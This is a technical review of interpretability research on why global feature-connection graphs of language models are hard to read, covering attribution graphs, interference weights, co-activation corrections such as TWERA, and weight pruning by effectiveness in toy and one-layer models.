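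Interventions gave a clearer result. The team suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features found with an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the correct language for all three languages. The change took effect at about four times the features' normal activation, far outside their usual range. One important link in this circuit works by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, so neither the attribution graph nor the virtual weights include it.

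A circuit for unfamiliar names also recurs across prompts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no record of him. Features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations, and features for known people and known answers suppress them when the question is about Michael Jordan. The team then asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Haiku named one that he had not written. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active here too, though more weakly, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

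### Groups of neurons across ten million prompts

All of these examples began with a prompt or feature that someone chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for reused units without choosing a behaviour first. They used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of transcoder features, and connected them by how often they mattered together instead of by their weights. Their method has four steps:

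1. For each of ten million prompts, estimate how much each neuron affects the most likely next token, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that token's log probability. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Connect two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected neurons. Repeat this at six levels of detail and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
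4. Test each community on new prompts by switching neurons off.

Without the adjustment for frequency in step 2, a neuron that is important on many prompts would seem to belong with everything. A null model for hubs deals with the same problem.

A community "explains" a prompt if it passes three tests within some set of layers. Switching off the community must change the prediction substantially. Switching off nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers must also change it, which shows that the layers matter. The prediction must stay almost the same when those layers keep only the community and a few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts.

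One community consists of six neurons in six layers and makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed most predictions considerably. Keeping only these six and four neurons that are always important, out of 86,016 in those layers, largely preserved the predictions.

Another community, made up of eight neurons involved in addition, helps the model complete "43 active cases (40 at the border and" with "three". Without it, the model's top choice is "four". A multiplication community is involved in explicit products, prime factorisation and converting kilometres to miles. These results come from a different model and involve no transcoder, so they add independent support for the idea that language models use the same arithmetic components in many kinds of text.

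Together, the communities explained 10.3% of held-out prompts. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. In a smaller run with a million prompts, the real communities explained 9.94% and the shuffled ones 2.91%. The grouping therefore matters, but the shuffled communities still reached nearly a third of the real ones' coverage.

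Even the 10.3% figure includes partial explanations, because a prompt counts as covered if a community accounts for the contribution of a single layer while the other layers run as usual. Coverage falls to 8.7% if one community must account for at least four of the model's 32 layers, and to 3.3% if it must account for at least twelve.

Most of what the communities do is also fairly simple. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort the communities at one level of detail into eight classes, and they warn that some labels may be wrong. Completing common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31.3% of the explained prompts, and suppressing particular words for another 19.6%. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying from earlier text, accounted for 2.9%. Communities at that level explained at most 5.7% of all prompts, so retrieval and computation accounted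 for less than 0.2% of them, even though a quarter of the main dataset was mathematical text.

More of the model may consist of small reusable groups than these figures show. The method assigns each neuron to only one community at each level of detail, which can separate neurons that work together. It also examines only the last token of each prompt, so in a sum such as "2+5=" it would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions.

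Some communities are also highly redundant. When only the six "an" neurons and the always-important ones were left in their layers, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, but removing three could change the prediction considerably. In a community that copies names from earlier text, removing one particular neuron was enough to disrupt the result. An analyst who tested connections one at a time would find the copying neuron but could easily dismiss the six "an" neurons.

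## Why the full graph could not be read, and the return to single prompts

Researchers have managed to read connections, such as those in addition and refusal, only in parts of the global graph that they had narrowed down in advance. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at connections more widely, they found most hard to understand. They suspect this is because many of the largest virtual weights are probably interference, and because virtual weights leave out every effect that passes through attention. For most of their work they used attribution graphs instead, which avoid most of the interference but are less general.

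### The strongest connections of one feature

One feature in 18L promotes the names of games as the next token. Ameisen and colleagues ranked this "say a game name" feature's connections by the size of the virtual weight. The most sensible entries near the top were another "say a game name" feature and a feature for Ultimate frisbee. Many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games.

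Noise can fill a list like this even when a feature has real connections. If accidental weights follow a normal distribution, about six of 10 million possible partners would have weights more than five standard deviations from zero by chance. A useful connection would have to be at least that large to stand out. Olah and colleagues regard the overlap in size between useful and useless weights as a critical part of the problem. If the sizes did not overlap, an analyst could ignore the small weights.

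### Strong connections between features that never meet

To see whether the game feature was typical, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from 18L, spread evenly over the layers. All were active on addition prompts and appeared in their pruned attribution graphs, so they were not obscure features. The researchers computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, then recorded which pairs were ever active on the same token in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data. If a pair was never active together, they treated its connection as unused.

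Most of the weights were small, and most of the smallest ones were unused. More surprisingly, a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused. If the team used its largest CLT, the sampled features had nearly 10 billion connections, so the top one in a million would be nearly 10,000 weights.

It is normal for two features never to be active on the same token. In the largest CLT for 18L, an average of 88 of the 10 million features are active on each token, so a typical feature would be active on about 1,300 of the 150 million tokens. Two unrelated features that are each active this often would have only about a 1% chance of ever being active together. The result is still suggestive because the weights are large. A large positive weight means that the source pushes the target strongly towards its threshold whenever the source is active.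 If the model relied on that connection, the two features should be active together at least occasionally.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result "not conclusive proof" of interference, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection matters. A target may also need support from a second input. For example, the connection from Haiku's 6+9 feature to totals ending in 25 looks unused on 36+59 but should matter on 16+9. Attention can also connect a source and target that are never active on the same token. If a head copies the source's output to a later token almost unchanged, the source can activate the target there with nearly the same weight.

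The count could also understate interference, since a connection counted as used even if its source and target were active together only once, by chance, in 150 million tokens. It reveals little about negative weights, because a source that always suppresses its target will never be active alongside it.

### Correcting the weights for co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to reduce interference. One is to keep only the features active in a narrow domain, as they did for addition. The other is to rescale each virtual weight by how its two features behave on real text. Write E[ ] for an average over many tokens, and a(s) and a(t) for the activations of the source and the target. The simpler of their two corrected weights is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

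ERA(s, t) = E[a(s) × 1(a(t) > 0)] × V(s, t)

The term 1(a(t) > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the source's average contribution to the target through the residual stream, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero. It resembles an average of attribution graphs over many tokens, but it leaves out contributions that pass through attention.

When a feature is only weakly active, the text often has little to do with its main meaning. The team therefore preferred a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

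TWERA(s, t) = (E[a(s) × a(t)] / E[a(t)]) × V(s, t)

Dividing by the target's average activation prevents a target from scoring low merely because it is rarely active.

For example, suppose a target is active on two tokens out of ten, at 4 on the first and 1 on the second. It has two inputs:

- Source A has a virtual weight of 4, but is active only on tokens where the target is inactive.
- Source B has a virtual weight of 0.5. It is active at 3 on the first token and 1 on the second, and inactive on the rest.

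For A, both corrected weights are zero. For B, they are:

ERA = ((3 + 1) / 10) × 0.5 = 0.2

TWERA = ((3 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 10) / ((4 + 1) / 10) × 0.5 = 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3

The raw weights rank A far above B, and both corrections reverse the order.

When the team ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top entries made sense. The other "say a game name" feature and the one for Ultimate frisbee stayed on the list, while many unrelated concepts disappeared. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the virtual weights contained useful information that interference had hidden.

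This evidence comes from one feature, judged by eye, and part of the improvement was bound to happen because features that are active on the same tokens tend to concern the same subject. Ranking by co-activation alone might also produce a sensible list. A better test would keep the co-activation statistics, shuffle the virtual weights, and check whether the list becomes less sensible. The team does not report this test.

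### What TWERA gets wrong

TWERA can promote connections that are almost absent from the weights. In the example above, suppose a third source has a virtual weight of 0.05 but an activation of 40 on both of the target's tokens. Its TWERA is 40 × 0.05 = 2, which puts it above source B. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with extremely small virtual weights but strong TWERA values. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation and does much more than remove large interference weights.

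Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA also depends on the dataset. Measuring co-activation on computer code would give a different graph from measuring it on news articles, even with the same model and transcoder.

Inhibition is the hardest problem. Suppose a source feature has a virtual weight of −4 and always keeps its target inactive. The two are never active together, so E[a(s) × a(t)] and TWERA are both zero. The connection may be essential to the model, but it gets the same score as interference between two unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues expect any filter based on co-occurrence to miss such weights.

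A better filter would have to measure whether a connection helps the model. So far, this has been practical mainly in very small networks. For instance, in a toy model of interference in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a learned score separated useful weights from useless ones better than TWERA did.

### Connections that run through attention

Even a perfect filter would leave the graph incomplete, because virtual weights omit attention. Attention carries signals between tokens, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that it also carries some of the influence between features on the same token.

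An analyst could compute a separate fixed weight for each attention head, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for the greater-than task. But each weight has an effect only when its head attends from the target's token to the source's token, so the analyst also has to know when that happens.

Signals can also pass through several heads in succession, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Suppose a model has ten heads per layer and the features are ten layers apart. At each layer the signal can pass through one of the ten heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives 11^10, or about 26 billion, routes between them. Each route has its own fixed weight, and many of those weights would presumably be interference too.

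### Why Anthropic turned to single prompts

The failed test of the global graph was not the reason Anthropic adopted attribution graphs. Its researchers had been discussing interference since at least 2022. They saw signs of it in a one-layer language model in 2023, and one of them, Hoagy Cunningham, investigated these further in unpublished work in early 2024. Ameisen and colleagues published attribution graphs and the disappointing results for 18L in the same paper, on 27 March 2025.

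On 29 July 2025, Olah and colleagues, who had all worked on that paper, wrote that avoiding interference weights had been their "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs. They were recalling this four months after the graphs were published, but the earlier work makes their account credible. The game feature and the sample of 1,000 features were therefore examples of a problem the researchers already expected. Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues had already traced transcoder features on single prompts in 2024.

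The same note suggests that interference may be the fundamental bottleneck for global analysis. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. These useless connections do exist in the model, and one hypothesis is that they help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

### Pruning a graph for one prompt

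Restricting the analysis to one prompt removes most interference, because inactive sources contribute nothing to an attribution graph and the graph omits inactive targets. On a ten-token prompt, 18L's largest CLT would have about 880 active features out of 10 million. Some interference remains when unrelated features are active together, but the source does change the target's activation on that prompt, so the edge correctly describes what happened.

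Even so, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it in three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same target, so that each target's inputs add up to 1.
2. Calculate each node's influence on the output. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output.
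3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence. Then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

If feature Z supplies half of the input to feature X, and X supplies 60% of the input to the output, then the path through X gives Z an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To add up all paths at once, the team puts the scaled edges in a matrix A and calculates:

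A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and each power of A covers paths with that number of edges.

With the default settings, pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Completeness, a score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph explains, falls by about 20%. Other thresholds give a different balance between size and completeness. For a prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

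A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt.

The influence scores also predict the effects of interventions on the model. Besides the rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of one feature on another, Ameisen and colleagues found that the scores predicted how much removing a feature changed the model's output. They were better predictors of this than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. Both tests ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, so they show that the graph can be used to identify the features that matter, but not that it gets the direction of each effect right. The paper gives no comparable figure for virtual weights.

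### What one prompt leaves out

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, which records the steps a program took in one run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They think transcoders may also break up structures that span many inputs. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in number representations, but attribution graphs of addition show lookup-table features instead.

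A second gap is inactive features. The graph for the question about Michael Jordan, for example, leaves out the features for being unable to answer, although their suppression is an important part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing this prompt with the one about Michael Batkin and looking for features active on at least one of the two. This works if a researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. Without one, the researcher would have to consider tens of millions of inactive features. Moving to a global graph doesn't solve the problem, because filters such as TWERA discard the same inhibitory connections.

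Some graphs also end in correction terms, which have no inputs to trace. In one example, a user hid a request for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction terms, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

### Combining graphs from many prompts

In their 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed merging attribution graphs into a more global picture as an open question. Several groups have since tried parts of this. One obstacle is that the same step can involve different features on different prompts, as Anthropic's researchers found with the twelve sentences that end in "during". Comparing graphs therefore requires grouping features that play the same role into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic method that covered all the cases they needed.

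In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a language model to group the features based on their descriptions. They tested this on 100 prompts that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state that contains Dallas before naming that state's capital. The language model produced a supernode for that step on 97 of them. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention. This makes it possible to read many more graphs, but the result is still a collection of separate graphs.

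Birardi and Paulo group the features in one graph by how they respond to four or five related prompts. One feature in Gemma-2-2B shows why the extra prompts help. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the feature peaks on "is" and seems to detect that word. On the other prompts it peaks on various small words just before "capital", so its role is to promote "capital" as the next word.

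To test the groups, the researchers suppressed the supernodes for one US state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers. The method worked about as well for fictional characters and their authors (77.8%), but less well for products and company founders (41.7%) and for paintings and painters (18.9%). These are best-case rates, because for each pair they tried seven combinations of supernodes and searched for an effective strength. They also ran a search for the random features, so the contrast for US states is still convincing.

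*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) combines prompts more directly, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B instead of transcoder features. For each neuron on each prompt, it calculates how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Two neurons count as similar if they match on both measures, averaged over the prompts where both appear. An algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, and the researchers choose how many groups there are.

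On the question about Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect on the answer by themselves. The researchers also applied the method to 150 variants of a prompt asking for medical advice. They found groups of neurons whose influence tracked how often the model gave harmful advice, a relationship that a graph of one variant could not have shown. Changing the activity of those groups changed how often the model gave such advice.

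Golimblevskaia and colleagues start from a single feature instead. Their CircuitLens method takes 100 texts that activate the feature and lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to its activation in each text. It drops contributors that appear in only a few texts, then groups the texts by how much their lists overlap. Each group can represent a different way of activating the same feature. The result covers many contexts but only one feature and its immediate neighbors in the graph.

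Combining prompts can also produce regularities that come from the prompts themselves. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs from 100 prompts per concept to explain why concepts such as toxicity and sentiment can be read from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The graphs differed in many features, but the features that best predicted the concept's strength appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers interpret these features as a shared core of the mechanism.

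Their examples support a weaker conclusion. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of the 100 prompts, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative ones, so it seems to detect the type of text. A feature for reasoning appeared on 71 multi-step prompts and on none that required simple recall. But it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may reflect only how the questions were worded. A random feature is also an easy baseline to beat, because it can't predict anything about the prompts unless it is active on many of them.

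Researchers can learn from many graphs without matching their features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning. They summarised each graph with statistics such as its density and the number of active features in each layer, then trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps. In arithmetic, the classifier rated an incorrect step as more suspect than a correct one 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative method. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the figures were 70.2% and 62.6%.

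The graphs therefore contain information about whether a computation is going wrong. But Zhao and colleagues found that the patterns differed greatly between kinds of task, so they had not found a general signature of faulty reasoning. None of these projects has produced a graph for a whole model. Each either combines prompts that a researcher chose because they are related, or examines the inputs of one feature at a time.

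### Explaining attention patterns

For some prompts, the most important step is choosing which tokens to attend to, and the original attribution graphs leave it out. Suppose Haiku is asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, with 1945 as option B. The original attribution graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because attention had copied information from the "B" in the question, but not why attention had selected B instead of A or C.

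Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this step. Before a head settles on its attention pattern, it computes a score for every earlier token. The score multiplies the residual stream at the current token, a fixed matrix W, and the residual stream at the earlier token. If both residual streams are approximately sums of feature vectors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

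a(i) × a(j) × [v(i) · W v(j)]

Here i is a feature on the current token, j is a feature on the earlier one, and v(i) and v(j) are their vectors. The largest terms show which pairs of features caused the head to attend to the earlier token. The part in square brackets does not depend on the prompt, so it is a kind of virtual weight for attention, with a separate value for each head.

The team also wanted to know which attention heads carried each edge. This is impractical with transcoders because there are exponentially many routes between distant features. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge could pass through more than one head in succession. However, edges that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. This version accounts for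 attention better but loses the fixed weights between features that made a global graph conceivable.

In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. When the team suppressed those features there and added them to option A or C, Haiku's answer changed accordingly. The method also explained how Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Some heads match features that look for a name with features for the names of aunts and uncles. When the team suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features for 3 to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku suggested generic names instead of repeating "Sally".

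The researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found that one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they conflict. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had assumed that the model would work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

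The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so the mechanism is not specific to fruit. The weights provide further evidence. Across pairs of features, the fixed terms in the score tend to be positive for the heads that detect a match and negative for the heads that detect a conflict. The researchers saw the same difference in the matrix W without using any features. They call their account of these heads preliminary, and they do not yet know how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

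Inhibition remains difficult here. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation has to include why the head did not attend to other tokens. The method also calculates scores for those tokens, including negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues still have to search through them by hand to find the ones that matter.

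## Measuring which connections matter in toy and one-layer models

TWERA and similar filters estimate a connection's importance from how its two features behave on real text. A more direct test is to remove the connection and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Each connection has to be measured separately, so Anthropic's researchers have worked with toy networks and a one-layer language model. They found many useless connections in both, but the language model still had far too many useful ones to read.

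### A network that copies its input

The first experiments, from July 2025, reuse a toy network that Elhage and colleagues had designed to study superposition. Olah and colleagues gave it 100 input features, each of which is zero 98% of the time. The network compresses them into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Here x is the list of 100 inputs, h is the compressed version and x′ is the output. Elhage and colleagues had asked how the features share the 20 dimensions. Olah and colleagues treated the same network as a very simple circuit, in which each input should connect to its own output and to nothing else. Combining the two lines gives the virtual weights between inputs and outputs:

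U = Wᵀ W

U has 10,000 entries, one for each pair of input and output. Ideally, the 100 entries that join an input to its own output would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be 0, but this is impossible with only 20 dimensions. If all 100 features have vectors of length 1, the squares of the entries must add up to at least 100² / 20 = 500. The correct connections contribute 100, so the others must contribute at least 400, which gives them a typical size of about 0.2. Training cannot remove these interference weights unless the network represents fewer features. The network can tolerate them because only about two features are active at a time.

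### Two definitions and two training runs

Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of an interference weight. Under one, a researcher would train a larger network that has a free weight for every pair of features, and would count any difference between its weights and the observed ones as interference. Under the other, a researcher removes a single virtual weight and measures the change in loss:

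ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

If ΔL is zero or negative, the weight is interference. The two definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the compressed network's weight is only 0.8, the first definition splits the 0.8 into a real weight of 1 and interference of −0.2, whereas the second counts all of it as real. The first is also less practical because the larger network might learn connections that have no counterpart in the compressed one. Olah and colleagues mostly used the second.

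They then trained another copy of the network from a different random start and compared the two sets of virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The task determines which connections are necessary, while the random start influences where each feature ends up in the 20 dimensions, and so which features overlap by accident. Olah and colleagues had stopped this training early because the results at that point looked more like those from real language models. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly between copies, while the interference weights became more regular but still differed.

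Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared the weights from features to output tokens in two one-layer language models. The resemblance is good evidence that interference weights occur outside toy networks.

Agreement between training runs would be hard to use to find the real weights of a large model, because an analyst would first have to match the features of one run with those of the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a close match for less than a third of features, even between two transcoders trained on the same model.

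### Cheap scores against the loss test

In the copying network, an analyst could find most of the real weights by picking the largest ones. Language models are harder because the sizes overlap, so Olah and colleagues designed a second network with the same problem. It has to imitate this circuit:

y = ReLU(A x − 0.1)

A is a random matrix in which most entries are zero. The network has 128 features in 16 dimensions. The features form eight blocks, and real connections occur only within a block. About one in ten of the possible connections within a block exists, giving roughly 200 real connections among 16,384 pairs. The researchers had some trouble finding settings in which real and interference weights overlapped and two training runs still differed in an informative way. Even with the chosen settings, the effect disappeared when the network was fully trained.

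Olah and colleagues used this kind of toy problem to compare the loss test with four scores that are quick to compute: the raw virtual weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the connection is in use. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many of the real weights they found, because missing a real weight that barely matters does little harm. But the total benefit was added up from tests that each removed a single weight, so it doesn't show how well the network would work with all the low-scoring weights removed at once.

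A further experiment helps to explain why large weights in 18L so often joined features that were never active together. Olah and colleagues made two sets of 100 features such that features from different sets never occurred on the same input. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Overlap between two features does no harm if they never occur together, so there is little training pressure to reduce it. This result only partly matches 18L, where the surprising weights were positive.

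Olah and colleagues also considered recovering the real weights mathematically. Compressed sensing can reconstruct a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements if each measurement is a weighted sum of the values. Virtual weights may not meet this condition. For example, suppose a network must double two features and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if compression added the weights for the two features, the result would be 4.

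All of these results are preliminary, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat them with low confidence. The hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples has some support, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested whether superposition makes a network easier to fool, using toy networks of the same size, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. It reports that changing the amount of superposition changes the network's robustness, and vice versa.

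### A language model written out as 331 million weights

Unlike a toy network, a language model has no known correct answer to check against, so in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) chose a model small enough to measure almost everything. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained its roughly 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code.

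They left out the usual rescaling of the residual stream, so the virtual weights in this model are exact. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added a correction for its reconstruction error, which let them write the model as six families of virtual weights. In the table, "input" means any of the 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions in the text, and the counts are calculated from these sizes.

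| Family | What each weight connects | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current input to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current input to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An input that a head attends to, to a possible next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An input that a head attends to, to a feature | 83.9 million |
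| QK | Two inputs, to a head's attention score for the pair | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. This expansion adds no new abilities, because every weight is a product of the model's own matrices. All of the weights have to pass through 256 dimensions or fewer, so interference is unavoidable.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

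Turner and colleagues ask two questions about each weight: how much it changes the model's predictions, and whether the change is for the better.

They call the size of the change *effectiveness*. It estimates how far the output probabilities would move if the weight were absent:

effectiveness(w) = ½ × E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to every logit, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts, with each token weighted by the probability p that the model gives it. E[ ] is again an average over many tokens of text. For a weight from a source with activation s to the logit of one token j, the formula becomes:

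effectiveness(w) = ½ × w² × E[s² × p(j) × (1 − p(j))]

The result is in nats, the usual unit of a language model's loss. An increase of one nat means the probability the model gives the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

The factor p(j) × (1 − p(j)) explains why a large weight can be ineffective. Suppose a source with an activation of 1 has a weight of 4 to a token whose probability is one in a million. Its effectiveness at that point in the text is ½ × 16 × 0.000001, or 0.000008 nats. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of ½ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 nats, which is 10,000 times as much.

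*Helpfulness* is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, as in the toy experiments. For a weight to the logit of token j, it has an exact formula:

helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − p(j) × (1 − e^(−sw))) + s × w × 1(j is correct)]

The first term is the benefit of no longer raising token j's probability, and it is negative when w is positive. The second is the harm from removing support for j when j is the correct token. With an activation of 1, a weight of 1 and a probability of 20%, the first term is about −0.135 and the second is 1 whenever j is correct. The weight therefore helps overall only if j is the next token more than 13.5% of the time that the source is active, and a positive weight to a token that never follows is always harmful.

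Effectiveness takes much less compute to measure than helpfulness. The researchers measured it for every virtual weight, using about 537 million tokens of text. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it can take a great deal of text to establish even the sign of a weight's helpfulness. They measured helpfulness for the weights in their worked examples and for random samples of weights, using about a billion tokens for the samples.

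### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers in the training data. After "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E", although no part of it ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current input gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score.

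The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Turner and colleagues believe this is the first time anyone has identified an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

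This weight is the largest of those from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead puts "T", the more common continuation, first and "E" second. The other top entries are also continuations in capitals that are pronounceable after "IN".

This family makes the example especially convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so the odd result cannot come from a badly trained transcoder or a mistaken feature label. However, the effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap that separates real weights from useless ones.

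### Features that raw weights describe well or badly

Raw weights sometimes do identify the connections that matter. The largest weights of one feature active on Chinese text promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights are also helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness barely changes the list.

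Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script, which are useless after French words. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some harmful weights still rank near the top alongside helpful ones. This is because effectiveness measures the size of a weight's effect, regardless of whether it helps or harms.

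The raw weights of a feature for line breaks give almost no idea of what activates it. The feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in code that declares one item after another. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on a token's position, while the weight from the newline token itself is small and easy to miss.

The position weights are misleading because position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and these two inputs nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

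The feature depends on both attention and inhibition. Attention detects code from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");". It supplies about as much input on a space or tab as on a newline, so attention alone would activate the feature on all three. However, the direct weights from whitespace tokens other than the newline are strongly negative, which keeps the feature inactive or weak on those tokens. The newline token has no such negative weight, so attention can activate the feature there.

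The most effective and most helpful weights into this feature are these negative ones, along with the one from the newline token. TWERA would have missed much of this inhibition. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by recalculating the feature's activation without the weight:

change in activation = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − s × w)

Here f is the actual activation and f_pre is the pre-activation. Suppose the threshold is 5, attention contributes 7, and the current token has a direct weight of −4. The pre-activation is 3, so the feature is off. Without the negative weight, the pre-activation would be 7 and the feature would be active, so the weight changes the activation by −7.

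Ranking connections by this measurement helped the researchers choose which ones to examine, but they still had to work out the role of attention separately and put the explanation together themselves.

### Removing the ineffective weights

Turner and colleagues removed the model's weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45% of the 331 million weights raised the loss by only 0.0001 nats. Removing 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

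A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 8.32 nats, while this one has a loss of 3.38, an improvement of 4.94. Removing 70% of the weights reverses only about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% reverses about 1.4%. Ranking by effectiveness worked far better than ranking by size at every level of pruning. Among the separate families of weights, the only exception was the negative weights from features to logits.

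But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights. To get down to roughly the size of the original model, the researchers had to remove 99%, which made the predictions much worse.

Effectiveness is still a useful guide at the top of the ranking. The researchers tested the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking by size did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones as consistently. Training evidently corrects a harmful connection only once it affects the predictions enough.

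### Why so many weights remain

Effectiveness ignores whether a weight helps, but a filter that kept every helpful weight would still leave tens of millions of them. Turner and colleagues estimated this by measuring the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. Some may have appeared helpful by chance, but the helpful share was still tens of percent when the researchers counted only weights whose benefit was statistically clear.

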